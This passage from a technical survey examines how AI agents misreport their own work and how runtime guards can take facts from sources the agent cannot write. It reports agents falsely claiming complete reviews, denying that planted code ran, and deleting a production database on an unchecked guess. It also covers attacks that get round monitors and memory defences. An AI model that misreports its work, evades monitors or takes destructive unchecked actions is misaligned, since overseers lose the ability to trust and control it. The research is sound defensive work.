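The usual way to catch such claims is to have a second language model read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judge models on tau2-bench using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success, counting ties as half. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

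The highest score any judge reached under any of the prompts was 0.64, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message from the transcript. The same judge scored 0.58 with the message left in, which fits Advani's explanation that judges treat confident closing language as evidence that the work happened. Sonnet 4.5 reached only 0.63 when given the benchmark's full specification of the task, including the expected actions.

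The judges' best AUROC on AppWorld was 0.54, but this is weaker evidence against them than it seems. Advani compared false successes with honest failures, so the runs in both groups had failed. A judge that recognized every failure would give both groups high scores and also have an AUROC near 0.5.

A simple statistical classifier trained on word pairs did better on tau2-bench, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its flags were false alarms, and a guard that wrongly blocked that share of the calls it flagged would be hard to use. Its AUROC also fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, because it had learned how false successes are phrased in one business. Advani recommends the classifier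 only for choosing which runs a person should review.

Newer judges with better instructions do much better. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that splits a report into separate claims and compares each with the record of what the agent did. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the same model was just asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The two studies don't contradict each other, because these percentages aren't on the same scale as an AUROC and the material was coding work instead of customer service. Together they suggest that judges fail when they assess the overall impression of a run, and that checking claims one at a time improves their performance.

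Even the better detector missed about one false claim in eight. It had access to the transcript, and the researchers scored it only on claims that the transcript could confirm or refute. If the cloud agent writes that an operator approved a change by telephone, the transcript can't show whether the call took place.

### Reviews that skipped files

In these studies, a false report usually follows a failure. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, examined work that the agent could have finished but didn't. They asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. The tasks included a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs before sign-off. Every set fitted within the model's context window, all the tools worked, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had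 scoped the review. A file counted as read if any tool result contained even one line found only in that file, which is a lenient measure.

Agents still left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review. In 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it. Smyth and colleagues classify runs with either a false claim or silence about the gap as misleading. By that measure, the share of incomplete runs that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

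The researchers had planted defects in the files, so they could also compare how many each group of agents missed. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but readers of their reports knew not to rely on the review as complete.

Suppose the cloud company asks its agent to confirm that all 40 of its volumes have backups. The agent checks 30 and reports that all 40 are backed up. The other ten may well have backups, in which case the report is true by luck. Smyth and colleagues would still count it as misleading, because their criterion is whether the reported work took place. A guard depends only on whether the backups exist, so some of the overclaiming they measured would not make it fail. But an agent that reports checks it never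 made will eventually report a backup that doesn't exist.

In 1,200 further runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are additional agents that take on part of a job. Requiring subagents led to more complete reviews, but 83 to 100% of the delegated reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, still failed to disclose the gap. The researchers point to Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to the user without verifying them. An agent that reports this way may not have checked anything itself.

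The researchers suspect that training causes the misreporting. If graders reward a convincing summary and can't tell whether the work was done, a model that admits a gap in its work may score lower than one that hides it. The researchers did not test this, though OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3.

The misreporting rates that Smyth and colleagues found can't be assumed to apply to other tasks. They designed the scenarios to require thorough reading, after simpler sets of files had failed to produce the behaviour reliably, and they did most of this design work with Claude Opus as the test subject.

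### Reports from real coding sessions

Benchmark designers choose the tasks, so records of ordinary use are a useful check on benchmark results. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. It identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work.

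That figure is a share of complaints. It comes to roughly 3,640 episodes, so these episodes occurred in at most 18% of sessions. The method misses false reports that no developer noticed and challenged in the chat. Tang and colleagues found that misreporting grew as a share of episodes over time while the overall rate of episodes fell, which doesn't show whether misreporting became more or less common.

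Yang, He and colleagues compared agents' work reports with the tool records that preceded them, rather than relying on complaints. They sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions that Tang and colleagues had also used. In 162 reports (37.24%), they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. They say this result describes their sample and is not an estimate for all coding agents, because the developers had volunteered their logs and worked in public repositories.

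They also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. Most of these claims, 69%, overstated what the work had achieved. Two smaller groups are closer to the facts a guard checks. In 13% of the claims, the agent misdescribed an observation, such as a count or a test result. One agent reported 14 pending tasks when the directory held 10. In another 8%, the agent attached real evidence to the wrong thing. For example, an agent pushed a fix and reported the production service as "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but it described the older version, which was still running.

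The cloud agent could make the same mistake with backups by copying last night's successful result into tonight's record before tonight's backup has started. The record would be false even though the agent copied a real result.

### Reports that the logs contradict

Two other teams compared agents' final reports with records of what had happened. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had to build or improve other agents. The builders' own records contradicted 6 of 42 final reports on agents built from scratch, and 3 of 19 reports on attempts to improve an existing agent's score. All nine contradicted reports claimed that the work was complete. For a guard, false claims of success are the dangerous kind of error because they can let a deletion through.

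Some of the agents that the builders delivered also misreported. Of 33 delivered modifications to existing products, 13 produced agents that reported outcomes contradicted by their own logs of effects or by the resulting state. One agent had to produce documentation in five categories but left four empty in every test and still declared its run complete. A company that buys or commissions an agent may therefore get one that misreports what it did.

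Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, used stricter evidence, from a monitor that ran outside the agent's environment and logged every change to the relevant files. They gave agents a routine data-processing job in a folder that also held a planted Python file with the same name as a standard library module, so Python could load it by mistake. If loaded, the planted file wrote a harmless marker file and then handed over to the real module, and the job continued normally.

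The planted code ran in 62 of 90 trials across 15 models. In 49 of those 62, no final report mentioned the problem. The prompt hadn't asked about security, so silence is weaker evidence of misreporting than a false statement would be. However, agents had expressed some awareness of the risk during 46 of the 62 trials, so the silence was not always due to ignorance. Three agents stated in their final reports that the code had not run, but the monitor had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions in those trials.

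In 10 of the 62 trials, the agent had deleted or overwritten the marker file by the end, so checking the folder afterwards would not always have exposed the denial. The final state of a workspace that the agent can edit is also agent-reported state.

### Where misreporting was rare

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, found much less misreporting. Parikh gave 14 combinations of model and agent software a small repository and a one-line instruction. Each repository contained a proper way to do the job and a shortcut that only made it look finished. Over 12 runs, most combinations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, and the worst did so twice. Parikh also compared final messages with command logs to find agents that claimed passing tests they hadn't run, failed to mention a destructive command, or edited files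 and said almost nothing about it. Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2 of 18, while most combinations never did.

The difference from the file reviews is plausible. A small repository takes little effort to read, so an agent has less reason to stop early and less to conceal if it does. But 12 clean runs are compatible with a fairly high rate of misreporting. If the runs were independent, an agent that misreported 22% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of producing 12 clean runs.

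Parikh also found that when a user insisted on something the repository's documentation contradicted, some agents always objected or pointed out the conflict, while Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash silently went along in all six replies. If an operator wrongly tells such an agent that volume 17 is a staging volume, the agent may copy the error into the record without comment.

### The PocketOS deletion

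The Railway deletion described earlier happened on April 24, 2026, and affected PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it had started on a routine task in the staging environment. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

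Afterwards the founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself. *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (gu-log, 2026) reproduces the reply, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether other environments used the same volume. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new signups, and that some couldn't find records for people who had come to collect their cars.

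The agent acted on a belief it had not checked. No false report caused the loss, though people often cite the incident as an example of an agent that cannot be trusted to tell the truth. No guard prompted the agent to report whether the volume was in production, and the agent submitted no record about it. According to TechSpot, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's decision.

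A guard that relied on the agent's own label would not have helped, though. The agent had not checked its belief, so it would presumably have given a false report of "staging" in good faith, and the guard would have allowed the deletion. To block the deletion, the guard would have had to check independently which environments used the volume.

The agent's explanation is also a self-report, written after its user demanded one. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* advises treating such details with skepticism. The deletion can be established without relying on the agent's word, but the account of why it happened depends on it.

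### From a measured rate to a guard's error rate

The table divides each count by the study's own denominator and then, where possible, by all runs or sessions.

| Study | What counted | Share in the study's own terms | Share of all runs or sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, tau2-bench | Success claimed after a failed task | 36% of failures | 6% |
| Advani, AppWorld | "Success" entered after a failed task | 75.8% of failures with an entry | 41% for the two agent designs |
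| Smyth and colleagues | Unread files denied or undisclosed | 80% of incomplete reviews | 55% |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreports that developers challenged | 23% of episodes | At most 18% |
| Yang, He and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37% of reports | Not known |
| Wang and colleagues | Builders' completion claims contradicted by records | 15% of final reports | 12% |
| Yang, Lu and colleagues | Denial that planted code had run | 5% of trials in which it ran | 3% |
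| Parikh | Final message at odds with the command log | 0 to 28%, by agent | The same |

None of these counts measures the error rate of a guard. Most of them concern whether work was finished, and of the four facts in the cloud example, only the backup is a finished task of that kind. A production label describes a standing property of a volume, an approval is something another person did, and a spending total is a number that an agent has to keep correct through dozens of updates. An agent might record approvals accurately and make mistakes with totals, or the reverse. To find the rate for its own guard, a company would have to compare its agent's entries with the billing ledger, the inventory and the approval system.

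Even that rate would apply only under the test's conditions. Nobody in these studies tried to mislead the agents, except by planting a file in the module-shadowing trials. An attacker who can put text in front of the cloud agent can look for wording that reliably produces a misreport and use it for the deletion they want.

If an agent misreports selectively, its error rate is no longer a good measure of the risk, even without an attacker. Suppose the cloud agent records its spending 1,000 times, and in 20 of those cases the true total would make the guard block the next job. If the agent makes random errors in 2% of its entries, it will get fewer than one of those 20 wrong on average. If it instead understates the total in exactly those 20 cases, its error rate is still 2%, but the guard blocks none of the 20 jobs. Both agents are 98% accurate overall, so a proof has to treat random errors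 differently from errors the agent chooses.

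## Getting the facts from sources the agent cannot write

The most direct remedy for misreporting is for the guard to ignore the agent's entries and look up the day's spending elsewhere, such as in the billing ledger. For that fact, the guarantee then depends on the ledger, the code that reads it and everyone who can edit either, instead of on the agent's accuracy or honesty. Each design below also replaces trust in the agent with trust in another source, so a company has to ask how good that source is and how much more it now has to trust.

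### Four tests for a source

A source can replace the agent's report in a guarantee if it passes four tests:

1. The agent cannot write it.
2. It measures the fact that the rule needs.
3. It is fresh enough.
4. Every relevant action reaches it.

The audit of write access shows whether a source passes the first test, but a source can pass it and still be useless. Suppose only the provider can write to the billing ledger, and the provider posts charges six hours late. If the agent has spent $900 today and the ledger shows $300, the guard will allow the $600 job, just as it did when it read the agent's file. The ledger's entries are true, but they are missing the latest charges. A catalogue entry for PocketOS's backups would have failed the second test, because those backups were on the volume that the agent deleted.

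The fourth test is the hardest to check with a single record. The guard's journal, for example, omits any job that bypassed the guard. Zhao therefore wants a log's completeness tested against a second record that the agent does not write, and treats any event missing from both records as still unproved.

The agent's report can still help locate evidence. *VeriCUA* (2026), a system that checks whether an agent has completed a task on a computer, labels evidence as attested or asserted. A database query made after the action can provide attested evidence, whereas the agent's completion message is only asserted. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look, but it can't establish on its own that the agent met a requirement. If the evidence doesn't settle a requirement, it stays "unknown". The cloud agent could tell the guard which catalogue entry holds the backup of volume 17, and the guard could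 look up that entry.

How a guard extracts a fact from a source also affects what the company has to trust. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sorts the facts in its guard by how it obtains them. Ordinary code computes some directly from structured system state. A language model extracts others from text, choosing from a fixed list of values, and simple logic combines the two kinds. An automated solver checks the policy over all combinations of these values before deployment, but it doesn't check the extraction. If the cloud company's operators approve changes by email and a model decides whether an email amounts to approval, the company has to trust that model too, and anyone who can write to the mailbox can try to mislead it.

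### Reading the backend before each call

The guard in *LEANGUARD* reads its facts from the system that the agent acts on. Its rules are programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. If the cloud company used this design and the agent asked to delete volume 17, the guard would read the facts about that volume from the company's cloud system.

The software that hosts the agent intercepts the request and treats it as untrusted data. An adapter, code written for this backend, then takes a snapshot of the backend and derives the facts the rules need, such as whether the volume serves production. Each snapshot carries a revision, a short fingerprint computed from all the state the decision depends on. The revision changes if any of that state changes.

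The guard also keeps a journal of each earlier call, its outcome, and the facts as they stood when the call went out. Later tool output can't overwrite those facts. The journal lets a rule refer to the past, for example by requiring that the agent has read a volume's record before changing it.

If the rules require a person's consent, the host shows the user the exact action, its arguments and the resource it affects. The confirmation can be used only once, for that action at that revision. For example, a user's approval to delete volume 17 does not cover deleting volume 18, or a second attempt to delete volume 17 next week.

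The guard then evaluates its rules, which come in three kinds. A permit authorizes a class of action, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid rules an action out. The decision is

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (everything evaluates without error),

counting only the rules that apply to the call. The last condition makes the guard fail-closed, meaning that it blocks a call when a needed fact is missing or malformed. A missing production label, which could open the way to deletion under a Datalog rule, is an error here, and the guard blocks the call. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* do the opposite. If a gate itself crashes, the call goes ahead, which avoids blocking legitimate work because of a bug. These gates still raised the success rate of a small model, GPT-4o mini, on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, because they stopped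 writes that would have left the database in a wrong state without any error message. But a safety guarantee can't rest on a gate that opens when it fails, since an outage of the inventory service might then permit every deletion.

Before an allowed call goes out, the guard records a reservation for it. If the connection drops after the agent starts a $600 job, nobody knows whether the job is running. The reservation remains, so the $600 still counts against the cap and the guard doesn't retry automatically. *AID-Guard* (2026) also never treats a missing response as proof that nothing happened. It keeps its authorization records in a database so a crash can't erase them.

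### What the LEANGUARD theorem guarantees

At each decision, the guard considers the proposed call, the facts from the adapter, and the journal. The admission theorem in *LEANGUARD* shows that if the guard returns "allow", these inputs together satisfy the policy, as defined separately in temporal logic. The theorem holds for every policy and every possible history, and Lean checked the proof. The runtime sends a call only after the guard allows it.

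The theorem is about c, which is the recorded state. To protect the environment itself, the guarantee needs two conditions:

- The observations faithfully reflect the backend.
- Every consequential tool call passes through the guard.

If both conditions hold, the agent can't cause any change that the policy denies. The first condition fails if an adapter reads a tag the agent can edit or a six-hour-old copy of the ledger. The second fails if the agent finds an access token on a user's machine.

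The company therefore has to trust the backend, the adapter, the host, the confirmation screen and the rules. For customer-service tasks in retail, airline and telecom, the rules came to 583 lines of Lean. An AI tool drafted them from the written policies, and people reviewed and corrected the drafts. The proofs wouldn't reveal a missing rule.

### Results with and without a source of approvals

The researchers tested five Qwen models on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, the customer-service simulation that Advani also used. Without the guard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database. With it they made none, because by design the guard sends out only calls that the policy allows. When the guard's refusals named the broken rule, task success was 70.9%, compared with 72.7% without the guard, a difference that could easily be chance. When the refusals gave no reason, success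 fell to 68.9%.

The weak point of this test is how it recorded consent. There was no real customer to use a confirmation screen, so a separate language model read the dialogue and decided whether the customer had agreed. Some of its records were wrong, including one approval that left out the customer's payment limit, and the guard then applied its proved rules to that false approval. The agent hadn't written the approval, but the model had inferred it from a conversation in which the agent took part.

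The second benchmark, DTap, includes both attacks on agents and benign tasks. The guard cut the success of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also cut success on the benign tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, mostly because of how the researchers set up the test. They gave each session permission to read the customer's records and public data but not to write, and they supplied no confirmations, so the guard blocked every booking, trade and email, including legitimate ones.

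The 1,918 benign cases that an agent solved without the guard but failed with it confirm this. In 992 of them, the guard first intervened by refusing to register a patient, a step all the medical tasks needed. In another 810, it first blocked a write for which nobody had issued authority or approval. Only 103 cases began with a fail-closed check, for example because the guard couldn't determine what a call would do. In telecom, where benign tasks rarely need to write, success stayed at 75% while direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

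The drop to 12.5% thus occurred because the rules required approvals that no source supplied. A company that adopts such rules needs someone available to approve changes, or its agent will do little besides read. The same setup makes the attack figures look better, because most attacks require the agent to write. A deployment that allowed legitimate writes would probably block fewer attacks and complete far more work.

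### Observing what a command does

An adapter can look up the right facts only if it knows what a call will do. The effect of "delete volume 17" is easy to determine, but the effect of "run this script" is hard to determine because it may be impossible to infer the script's contents from its name and arguments. LEANGUARD blocked general shell commands on DTap for this reason.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command before deciding whether to keep its effects. The command runs in a disposable layer over the file system, so it can read the real files but its changes go to a scratch area. The system records the command's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server, and a proxy holds any outgoing network traffic. From these observations, the system infers a list of simple actions, such as "copy file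 A to file B" or "upload file B to this address". If the policy permits them all, the system keeps the changes and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

In one example, an agent is allowed to upload a status report but not a sensitive list of servers. It uploads the report, overwrites the report file with the server list, and then repeats the upload with exactly the same command. The system decides whether to allow each upload without using any description from the agent. It allows the first and blocks the second because it detected the sensitive data moving into the file.

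The system can't follow individual bytes inside a program, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, the system treats the second file as containing data from the first. A search through every file on the machine therefore counts as reading the secret ones. These searches caused 17 of the 74 false alarms in the tests.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. The system blocked all 344 attacks in scope and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, a monitor based on a language model, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and had a false alarm rate of 9.7%. Attacks were in scope only if the system could trace and model everything the agent did. This excludes runs with background processes or database queries, which the system can only block outright, and attacks that look like permitted work, such as malicious code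 added to a file that the agent may edit. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy by running it on benchmark traces, so the system would probably make more errors in a new environment.

The design also requires trusting the operating system's kernel, the tracing software, the disposable file layer, the proxy, and the code that turns observations into actions. In early versions, that code had gaps, and an AI agent told to get past the monitor succeeded in 40% of attempts, partly because the tracing missed hard links, which give one file several names. After two rounds of repairs, the rate was zero.

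The proxy matters most for the cloud company because a deletion at the provider is a network request. A proxy could have held the delete command in the Railway incident. However, it would have to decrypt the traffic to read the request, and the tested version decrypts secure web traffic only for simulated services. The request also shows only that the agent is trying to delete volume 17, so the guard still has to check the inventory to find out whether the volume serves production.

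### What a file proves when the agent created it

Guards often look for a file as evidence that the agent did some work. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to stop agents from skipping steps in long tasks. It keeps two records of progress. The agent writes the claimed state, and only the orchestrator, the program that starts each stage, can write the authoritative state. At the end of a stage, a validator looks for the required files on disk and ignores the agent's claim to have finished. If files are missing, the orchestrator sends the agent back with a list of them, and it stops the run after a set number of retries.

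This arrangement prevents the agent from advancing the official record by declaring success. But the agent usually created the files that the validator finds, so their contents are agent-reported state by the definition used here. Suppose the cloud agent must check the backups of 40 volumes and leave a report on each. If it checks only 30, it can still write 40 reports, and a validator that counts files will accept them. Huang and colleagues argue that fabricating files takes too long to be worthwhile. That may hold for elaborate files, but a language model can write ten short reports in seconds.

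The StateGate experiment shows that a file count can be a poor measure of how much a system has analysed. Four systems searched the same software for a hidden security flaw. One of the three comparison systems produced 25,232 files of decompiled source code (code reconstructed from the finished program) but analysed only 19 of them and missed the flaw. StateGate produced 178, analysed them all and found it. A gate that only counted source files would have given the comparison system the better score. The experiment covered only one flaw in one program, so it illustrates the problem more than it measures it.

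A file is good evidence when the rule concerns the file itself and the guard tests it. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) gives the example of a software patch that must pass the developer's test suite. The verifier reruns the tests, so it doesn't matter that the agent wrote the patch, as long as the agent can't edit the tests. The guard could likewise restore a backup on a separate machine and compare the result with the volume. If they match, the backup is good, whoever made it. But a file containing the words "backup verified" is a claim about the backup, and rereading the file can't confirm it.

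### Changes between the check and the action

Even a correct reading can be out of date by the time an action takes effect. Suppose the guard reads the inventory at 14:00:00 and finds that volume 17 is a staging volume with no server attached. One second later, an engineer attaches it to a production server. The guard allows the agent to delete the volume, the request reaches the provider at 14:00:02, and the production server loses its data. This happens even though the inventory was correct when the guard read it, the guard applied its rule properly, and none of the facts came from the agent.

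Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it for language-model agents, which often read something in one step and act on it several steps later. It tested rewriting prompts, monitoring the state, and merging tools as defenses. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the three together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. That reduction is too small for a guarantee. A revision number in the guard's snapshot prevents the flaw only if something compares it with the current state at the moment of deletion.

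The provider can make that comparison, because it carries out the deletion. In conditional execution, the request includes a condition, and the target checks it and acts in one indivisible step. The guard sends "delete volume 17 if its version is still 42". If the engineer's change has raised the version to 43, the provider refuses, and the guard starts again with a new snapshot. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) lists existing forms of this mechanism, including the If-Match header in web requests, the resourceVersion field in Kubernetes (a system for managing servers) and condition expressions in Amazon's DynamoDB database.

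The version number has to change whenever the fact being checked changes. If the provider records an attachment only on the server's entry, the volume stays at version 42 and the deletion succeeds. An unnecessary version change is less dangerous. If someone corrects a typo in the volume's description, the version changes and the provider refuses a harmless deletion. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar error in an early version of its system, which compared the identifiers of authorization records. When another program regenerated a record with the same content but a new identifier, the system blocked actions that were still authorized.

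A more precise condition names the facts themselves, such as "delete volume 17 if it is marked staging and nothing is attached". This permits the deletion after a harmless edit, but whoever writes the condition must include everything the rule requires. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which a change of version triggers a new inspection to determine whether the change undermines the reasons for the action. In its example, an agent proposes an £80 refund on a defective order and waits for approval. A new version of the order matters if someone has refunded it in the meantime. The target must still make the final check and the refund in one step.

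Spending has the same gap when several jobs run at once. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two operations that each check a budget after 9 credits have been spent. Each fits within the limit on its own, so both go ahead, and spending exceeds the limit at 11 credits. With $900 spent under the company's cap, two $60 jobs could pass in the same way and bring the total to $1,020. Reservations solve this if the guard checks the total and records the reservation in one indivisible step, because it then counts $960 as already committed when it checks the second job.

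Human approval stretches the gap between checking the state and acting on it from seconds to hours. If an operator approves a job after lunch based on the morning's spending, other jobs may have used up the budget by then. The guard has to reserve the money while the operator decides, or check the total again afterwards. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter design that cancels every outstanding reservation when the policy or the relevant state changes. The design also ties each reservation to one exact effect, so the agent can't get approval for one operation and carry out another.

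Conditions work only within one system. The provider can check its own inventory while it deletes a volume, but it can't check another company's backup catalogue in the same step. In that case, the guard must first keep the outside fact from changing, for instance by locking the backup against deletion until the volume is gone.

### Protecting stored context

Agents and guards both keep records between sessions, and developers often protect these with digital signatures. A signature shows who wrote a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is the latest one. If someone replaces the current records with copies from this morning, a total of $900 goes back to $300, and every signature is still valid.

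Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on an agent's memory in *ELEPHANTAGENT*. A company's instruction file first approved an outside service for reviewing code, and a later version withdrew that approval for confidential code. The attacker restored the old version and then waited for the agent to send a confidential patch to the outside service. Jin and colleagues tried five existing defences. With four of them, the agent leaked the patch in all 10 trials, and with the fifth it did so in 7 of 10. One of the four signs every memory entry, but the attacker had restored old entries whose signatures were still valid.

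Their own design computes a fingerprint of the agent's tool descriptions and memory after each query and stores it in a ledger on separate machines. Before the next query, it recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the latest ledger entry. If the two differ, the agent doesn't run. This stopped the attack in all 10 trials and added 2–7% to the running time of coding tasks. The company has to trust the special hardware that isolates these components from the rest of the machine, the software inside it, and the user who approves the starting state. A guard could protect its own journal in the same way.

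This protects the continuity of the record, but a false statement can also have a continuous history. If the cloud agent writes in its notes that volume 17 has a backup, the ledger will preserve that sentence whether or not the backup exists. In another test, the attacker altered an ordinary file outside the protected memory. The agent read the file as part of its work, and an instruction the attacker had planted in it entered the agent's memory as a normal tool result. Every continuity check passed in all 10 trials. Jin and colleagues could undo the damage only after a second model had read the history and found where the instruction came in.

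He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, state the point formally. For a stored claim v with content φ,

Admitted(v) ⇏ True(φ), Authenticated(v) ⇏ True(φ), Supported(v) ⇏ True(φ).

A claim is admitted if it is in the official store, authenticated if its recorded author wrote it, and supported if its evidence satisfies the policy. None of these implies that the claim is true, and an unsupported claim may still be true. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly concludes that signing an entry in an audit record doesn't make its content valid.

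He and Yu therefore give every stored claim a type. An observed event must come from an approved recording device or channel. A message from an identified person can become an attributed report, but never an observed event. A model's guess can't become either, however often the agent stores and retrieves it. Their system controls what an agent may say about itself and its user, and they tested it only on 24 cases they wrote themselves. It released none of the 19 unsafe statements without qualification, while a simpler rule based on source tags released 18. A guard could use the same types for actions. The deletion rule would then accept an observed entry in the backup catalogue and reject the agent's note about it, even if the note was signed, current and unaltered.

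### A source for each fact in the cloud example

The company can now choose a source for each of its four facts. All four choices assume that only the guard holds credentials for spending money or changing volumes. Any source may also be wrong, but a second record can reduce that risk.

| Fact | Source | Safeguard at the moment of action | What the company now trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend so far today | The guard's journal, with each job entered at its maximum cost | The guard checks the total and reserves the cost in one step | The price list, the provider's time limits and the journal's storage |
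| Whether the volume serves production | An inventory field that only operators can set | The provider deletes only if the field still reads "staging" and nothing is attached | The inventory and the operators who fill in the field |
| Whether a backup exists | The backup service's catalogue, searched by the volume's permanent ID | The guard locks the backup before it deletes the volume | The backup service and its lock |
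| Whether an operator approved | The operator's own entry in the approval system | The approval matches this exact call and nobody has used it before | The approval system, the operator's login and the code that builds the screen |

The billing ledger is missing from the first row because its charges arrive late. The guard avoids this delay by entering each job in the journal before it starts. Suppose the guard enters job i at vᵢ, its hourly price times its maximum running time, and the job actually costs wᵢ. The provider stops the job at the maximum, so vᵢ ≥ wᵢ. When the final charge appears in the ledger, the guard replaces vᵢ with that charge. Each entry is therefore at least the job's true cost, so the journal's total R is at least the true total S, as the guarantee requires. The drawback is that part of the company's budget can sit idle. A $10-an-hour job with a 24-hour limit ties up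 $240 until its final charge appears, even if it finishes after three hours and costs $30.

The list of attached servers isn't enough to establish the second fact. An agent with permission to detach volumes could detach one from a production server, wait until the list shows it as free, and then ask to delete it, and the list would be accurate throughout. The operators' field doesn't change when the agent detaches a volume, so the guard would still treat the volume as production. It would also require approval for the detachment itself. A new volume is also off limits until an operator fills in its field. The company could avoid some of that work by keeping staging in a separate account, where every volume gets the right label automatically.

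The catalogue can show that a backup finished last Tuesday, but the volume may have changed since. The safest course is for the guard to block further writes to the volume, order a new backup itself and wait until the catalogue records that it has finished. The backup must also be stored where the deletion can't reach it. An occasional test restore would show whether the service's backups work at all.

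The guard should build the approval screen from the inventory, so that the operator's approval does not depend on the agent's description. The screen should show the volume's production status, its size and the servers that use it. The agent can add its reasons for the request, as long as the screen labels them as the agent's.

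## Comparing agent reports with outside records

The billing ledger posts charges too late to guide each of the guard's decisions, but the company can still use it to check the agent's reports. Reconciliation means comparing an agent's report with a separately produced record and acting on any difference, as accountants do when they compare a firm's books with its bank statement. It is useful when a good source exists but is slow or expensive to consult, so the guard has to use the agent's figures in the meantime.

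### The reconciliation procedure

Suppose the agent runs job 88 and reports that it cost $40. The company reconciles the report in five steps:

1. Match the report to the ledger entry for the same job, using an identifier that the provider issued.
2. Set a tolerance, the largest difference that the company will put down to rounding or tax.
3. Compare the two figures.
4. Classify the report as confirmed if the figures agree within the tolerance, contradicted if they don't, and unknown if there is no usable entry.
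5. Act on the result.

With a tolerance of $1, the procedure gives these results:

| Agent's report | Outside record | Result | What the guard does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 88 cost $40 | Ledger charge of $40.30 | Confirmed | Enters $40.30 in its total |
| Job 89 cost $5 | Ledger charge of $200 | Contradicted | Enters $200, stops new jobs and alerts an operator |
| Job 90 cost $15 | No ledger entry yet | Unknown | Keeps the job on a list to check again |
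| Volume 17 has a backup | Catalogue shows that the backup failed | Contradicted | Blocks the deletion and alerts an operator |
| Volume 17 has a backup | Catalogue doesn't respond | Unknown | Blocks the deletion until the catalogue answers |

Matching fails if either record lacks enough detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but leaves out the query and the data it returned. Such a log scores well on coverage (the share of actions it records) but poorly on fidelity (whether each entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action). A ledger line that reads "computing, $200" with no job number has the same defect, because it can't be used to check any claim about job 88.

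The company also has to check the ledger against the reports, because a job that the agent never reported shows up only as a charge with no matching report. Each ledger entry should match at most one report. Otherwise, the entry for last night's successful backup could also confirm tonight's report.

A tolerance lets the agent misreport by small amounts. An agent that understates each of 40 jobs by $1 stays within the tolerance every time and hides $40 in total. The guard prevents this by entering the ledger's figure even when the agent's report is within the tolerance, as it does for job 88. A yes-or-no fact, such as whether a backup exists, has no tolerance.

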